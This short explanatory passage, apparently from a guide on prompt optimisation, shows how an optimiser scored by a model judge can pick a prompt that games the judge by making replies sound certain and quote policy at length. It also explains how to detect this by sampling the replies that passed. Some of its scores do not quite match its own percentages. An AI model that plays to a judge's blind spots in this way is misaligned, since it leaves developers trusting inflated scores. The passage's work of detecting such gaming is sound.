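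When a model judge provides the score, the optimiser can also find prompts that exploit the judge's mistakes. Suppose one prompt produces good replies 90% of the time, and the judge passes 40% of the bad ones as before, so the prompt scores 92%. A second prompt produces good replies only 85% of the time, but it instructs the assistant to sound certain and quote the policy at length. If that leads the judge to pass every bad reply, the second prompt scores 98% and the optimiser chooses it.

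Held-out requests wouldn't reveal this, because the judge would make the same mistakes on them. The developer has to read some of the replies that passed, not only those the judge rejected. With the first prompt, about 4% of the passing replies are bad, so a random sample of 50 would contain about two. With the second, about 15% are bad, so the sample would contain seven or eight.
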